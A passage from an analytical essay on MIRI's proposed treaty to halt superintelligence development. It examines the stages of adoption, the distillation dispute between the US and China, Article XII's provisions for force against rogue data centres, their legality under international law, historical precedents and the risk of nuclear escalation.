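Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. They sketch a possible route in six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation:

| Stage | Main steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and China renounce certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They begin tracking chips and researching verification. |
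| 2 | They open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on important AI systems and data centres, and announce major training runs in advance. |
| 3 | They negotiate binding limits and test ways of checking them. |
| 4 | The full agreement takes effect and other countries join. |
| 5 | Researchers work on alignment, and governments on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power. |
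| 6 | The world develops superintelligence safely. |

By December 2026 the United States and China had taken a few steps from the first two stages, but none that limited AI training or chips. Axios (2026) reported in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that they would hold a bilateral dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for AI to remain under human control.

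Even modest talks may be hard to turn into rules. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in June, argues that neither government has a single institution with the ability to test AI models, authority over national security, and access to top leaders. Stage 3 would need such institutions on both sides.

The United States and China are also quarrelling over distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Next Web (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026) reported that American security agencies had accused six Chinese AI firms of doing this on an industrial scale. Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. An American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap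 with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

The dispute also points to a gap in how the draft treats outsiders. A country with few chips could use members' models online and train its own models on the answers. This process, called distillation, takes much less computation than developing the same abilities from scratch. Scher and colleagues list a ban on such access only as an option. Distillation would mainly help outsiders catch up with existing models, but a country trying to build ASI could start its own research from there.

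## Force as the last resort

If sanctions and chip controls fail to stop a country from building ASI, MIRI wants other countries to stop it by force. Yudkowsky put this more bluntly in 2023 than MIRI's later documents do, and people still argue about what he meant.

### From the TIME article to the book

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky asked governments to fear a shooting war less than a violation of the moratorium. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, he said, they should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also asked governments to declare that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and said that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of such an exchange to make large training runs less likely.

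Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, or as encouragement for individuals to attack AI companies. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* complained that Yudkowsky wanted people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his policies might cause.

Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that he meant strikes with conventional weapons. The nuclear risk would be that the target might retaliate with nuclear weapons. He supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first, and he distinguished violence by individuals from lawful force, on which he thinks all effective laws and treaties ultimately rest. The article's wording supports him on both points. But Vice's headline was fairly accurate about his priorities, since the article ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing nuclear war.

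The clarification also does not answer a separate objection. In a forum discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a critic pointed out that Yudkowsky was proposing attacks on countries whether or not they had signed anything. Another participant called this an "unprecedented sanctioning of force" and noted that no such agreement had existed against nuclear proliferation. Yudkowsky accepted that most treaties bind only their signatories and that his proposal was extraordinary, but answered that a plan needing every country's consent could never work.

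The 2025 book keeps the policy but describes it more carefully. According to Reason's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, the book proposes that an international coalition use "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes" against rogue data centres. The word "conventional" rules out reading this as a call for nuclear strikes, and sabotage now comes before bombing. In a footnote, the book tells desperate readers that violence by individuals would be ineffective. It still accepts a risk of nuclear war, arguing that data centres can kill more people than nuclear weapons.

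*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for every effort to warn a defiant country before any attack, so that it doesn't miscalculate. The page also accepts war if that country chooses to escalate.

Reviewers disagreed mostly about the premise. UnHerd's reviewer thought that bombing a treaty-breaker's data centres would not be an overreaction if the book is right about artificial superintelligence. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* objected that the plan could easily start a thermonuclear war and relied on implausible trust between great powers. China, for example, would have to accept an American attack on North Korea.

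### What Article XII allows

The November 2025 agreement turns this policy into rules. Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build ASI in violation of the agreement's limits, or is about to. The target can be a member, an outsider or a private group.

Before using force, a member should try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, it may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips, or disable or bomb the facilities. Its response must be necessary and proportionate, and it must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical". It may not use the operation to take territory, extract resources or change the target's government.

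As soon as security permits, the attacker must also publish a statement of the attack's purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. The attack must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, or once the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips. Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows these rules.

The requirement to try peaceful measures first has an exception for emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". This exception could cover most of the cases that matter, because any active training run is time-sensitive. A run on 10,000 H100s crosses the Strict Threshold in 28 hours, while sanctions take months to work, and even the agreement's own questioning procedure gives a suspect five days to explain itself.

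The standard of evidence is also lower than it first appears, because an attacker doesn't have to show that a training run could produce ASI. The agreement treats unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build ASI. Read literally, Article XII could cover an attack on a project smaller than DeepSeek-V3. The proportionality requirement should rule that out in most cases, but the attacker is the first to judge what is proportionate.

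No one has to approve an attack beforehand. The Executive Council reviews it afterwards and can impose penalties if it finds that the attack was unnecessary, excessive or badly targeted. But the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* contains almost the same Article XII, but its council votes by majority and could rule against either country.

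Scher and colleagues hope their short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but concede that no agreement can stop a country from doing what it considers necessary for its security. This is realistic about superpowers, but giving every member the same freedom is harder to justify, because hostile neighbours could use the clause against each other. India, for instance, could cite a suspicious data centre as grounds for bombing Pakistan. Requiring countries outside the council to get its approval before attacking would reduce that danger without asking Washington or Beijing to give up anything.

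### Would an attack be legal?

Article XII rests on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". According to Article XII, the speed and scale of the danger from ASI may require states to act pre-emptively.

Many international lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. The traditional test comes from a dispute between the United States and Britain over the sinking of the steamer *Caroline* in 1837. Under this test, the need for self-defence must be so immediate that it leaves no time for deliberation. Far fewer lawyers accept force against a danger that may develop later. A high-level UN panel concluded in 2004 that states should take such cases to the Security Council. The Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor, although Yudkowsky cites the attack as a precedent.

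MIRI's best legal argument would be that waiting for an ASI to attack means waiting until defence is impossible. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts accepted a version of this reasoning. They thought a state could act at its last opportunity to defend itself, but only if the other side was clearly committed to an armed attack. A government building ASI to cure diseases or enrich itself would not be committed to an attack, even if its project ended up killing everyone. Current law has no good category for a state that endangers the world without meaning to attack anyone.

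A treaty can't easily fill this gap, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties it creates no obligations for a country that hasn't consented to it. Members could promise not to punish each other for bombing an outsider, but the outsider would keep its own right to self-defence. Members, however, have agreed to Article XII. The African Union's founding treaty offers some precedent for such consent, since it lets the union intervene in a member state in cases such as genocide. Lawyers still dispute how far a state can consent in advance to force against itself, and where a treaty conflicts with the UN Charter, the Charter prevails.

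The Security Council could provide a much firmer legal basis. It can authorise force against threats to international peace, and its decisions bind every UN member. In 2004 it used its powers to require all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. If the United States and China both wanted a similar resolution on ASI, they would still need Russia, Britain and France not to veto it. A resolution would therefore work better against a small holdout than against one of those three. Article XII mentions the Security Council only as something to try before using force.

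Legal objections probably wouldn't stop a government that believed an ASI was about to kill its people. They would still affect which countries joined the coalition, offered it bases and airspace, or sided with the target.

### What earlier attacks achieved

Scher and colleagues cite three attacks on suspected weapons programmes as precedents. All three did damage, but none settled the dispute behind it.

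| Attack | Immediate effect | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Desert Fox, 1998 | The United States and Britain bombed Iraqi military and weapons sites for four days | UN inspectors, who had left just before the bombing, didn't return until 2002 |
| Stuxnet, about 2010 | A cyberweapon destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges | Iran replaced them and expanded enrichment, and the code spread to computers in other countries |
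| Strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States badly damaged the main enrichment sites | Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors, and a larger war began in February 2026 |

The 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites caused fairly short delays. A leaked early American assessment put them at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Bombing a data centre could set most countries back longer, because they couldn't replace the chips. But the timing would matter much more. A trained model is a set of files that someone can copy onto a few drives and take elsewhere, so an attack after training has finished may achieve very little. The researchers and their methods would probably survive too.

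The attacks on Iraq also made its weapons programmes harder to see. After Israel destroyed Osirak, Iraq pursued a larger, secret nuclear programme, whose extent inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. With no inspectors in the country for four years after Desert Fox, the United States and Britain became convinced that Iraq still had forbidden weapons. They invaded in 2003, but Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles. An AI coalition could make the same mistake about a suspected data centre, or a third country could plant false evidence to provoke an attack.

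After the 2025 strikes, inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Article XII also depends on inspectors, since an attack should normally end once the coalition has verified that the threat is gone. A country whose data centres have just been bombed may not let inspectors in.

*If Anyone Builds It* uses the June 2025 strikes on Iran as evidence that limited force is an accepted way to stop dangerous technology. Events in 2026 weaken that example. Eight months after the strikes, the United States and Israel went back to war with Iran. Forever Wars' *When The War Goes AI, The Data Centers Will Be Targets* reports that President Trump then demanded "unconditional surrender" and a say in choosing Iran's next rulers. Article XII forbids attackers from seeking regime change, but a superpower could block any finding that it had broken that rule.

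In the same war, drones hit Amazon's cloud data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The Drey Dossier dates the strikes to 1 March. Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage. The Financial Times, as quoted in Forever Wars, described the strikes as probably the first military attack on one of the big American cloud companies.

These strikes show that even a country under heavy bombardment can disable commercial data centres with drones, which supports MIRI's view that AI infrastructure is vulnerable. But those were ordinary buildings, and a government expecting an attack could put its chips underground, as Iran did with its enrichment plant at Fordow. Only the United States has the bombers and 13-tonne bombs that hit Fordow in 2025, so most members of the coalition could not destroy such a site from the air.

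The Gulf strikes also show how easily a country at war could misuse Article XII. Iran had earlier justified a missile strike near Microsoft's operations in Israel by calling the company part of the enemy's war effort. A future attacker could describe a similar strike as protection against ASI. Requiring the attacker to name the dangerous activity publicly would help other countries test the claim, although the attacker could still withhold its evidence by calling it secret.

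### A violator with nuclear weapons

Iraq and Iran, the targets of the attacks in the table, had no nuclear weapons. If the United States and China led the coalition, Russia would be the most dangerous possible holdout. Yudkowsky used Russia as an example in the 2023 clarification, arguing that if the allies were certain to bomb a Russian GPU farm, they should say so long beforehand, because Russia might otherwise expect a nuclear threat to make them back down.

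Conventional attacks on nuclear powers don't always lead to nuclear war. In May 2025 India bombed Pakistani air bases, and the next month Ukrainian drones destroyed some of Russia's strategic bombers. Neither Pakistan nor Russia used nuclear weapons. But a coalition enforcing an AI halt would have to keep attacking until the target's AI project ended, and the target might see the project as essential to its survival.

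Great powers have also held back from attacking a future nuclear rival. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities and sounded out the Soviet Union about cooperating. The Soviets weren't interested, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. MIRI would expect more cooperation against ASI because every government would be in danger. But the other powers would have to believe in the danger strongly enough to risk a war over it.

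The nuclear risk that would be reasonable to accept depends on how likely the project is to kill everyone and how likely an attack is to prevent this. In the comments on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a reader who put the risk from AI at around 1% thought that Yudkowsky's proposals made no sense at that level. Another replied that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million.

That reply includes the number of lives at stake but not the chance that an attack would save them. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of killing eight billion people, an attack has a 50% chance of stopping it permanently, and a nuclear war would kill four billion. The attack would save 400 million lives on average, which would justify up to a 10% risk of nuclear war. With only a 10% chance of permanent success, the acceptable risk would fall to 2%.

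These numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out future generations, whose loss would make extinction much worse than a war with survivors. But the numbers show why people who share MIRI's fear of ASI might still oppose a particular airstrike. Earlier attacks mostly caused delays, so a strike's chance of permanent success could be low. A delay would be worth more if the coalition had a good plan for using it, such as negotiations or alignment research that was close to succeeding.

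Force is least useful if the violator is the United States or China. Article XII would allow either to bomb the other's secret project, but doing so would risk a war that might destroy both countries. Cyber sabotage seems more plausible between them, since the attacker can limit the damage and both governments can avoid public confrontation.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy based on this kind of sabotage, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state sought dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and cyberattacks and escalating to physical strikes on data centres if necessary. Fear of this response would discourage every state from trying. Unlike MIRI's agreement, the scheme needs no treaty and lets states keep developing AI.

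The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak on timing. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack because some of its submarines and missiles may survive, but sabotage has to succeed before the rival finishes its AI. The saboteur must find the project and recognise when ordinary AI development becomes a bid for dominance. If each side fears missing that moment, both have reason to attack early. One critic also objected that the strategy's proponents describe a system of threats as inevitable when they are recommending it.

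MIRI's agreement would make violations easier to recognize. Its training limits give all states the same definition of a violation, and registers and inspections would help them distinguish permitted work from a secret project. States would also have less reason to attack early, because the limits are meant to stop development well before anyone is close to ASI. But these advantages depend on a treaty that states haven't accepted, while the United States and China can already sabotage each other's projects.

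### Should the threat be public?

Most arms control treaties leave the threat of force unstated. Scher and colleagues state it openly because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences, which makes force less likely to be needed. They also think written rules can limit the misuse of force.

A commenter defending an AI treaty on Astral Codex Ten described a looser approach, in which other countries could choose whether to bomb a minor dictator who collected GPUs. This lets countries judge each case and avoids committing them to fight a nuclear power. But it also gives the dictator reason to hope that nobody will act, which is the miscalculation MIRI wants to prevent.

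Article XII lies somewhere between the two, since it allows members to attack but does not require them to. A government considering an ASI project would still have to guess whether anyone would risk a war to stop it, and a public threat that nobody carried out would make the next one less believable.

An open threat also gives a determined violator more reason to hide. It could build underground, spread its chips over many sites, or wait to break the rules until it could finish quickly. But hiding slows a project, limits its size and makes every employee a possible informant. The threat should therefore work fairly well against countries that need a large new data centre and many foreign chips, and much less well against a country that already has the hardware and a capable model to build on.
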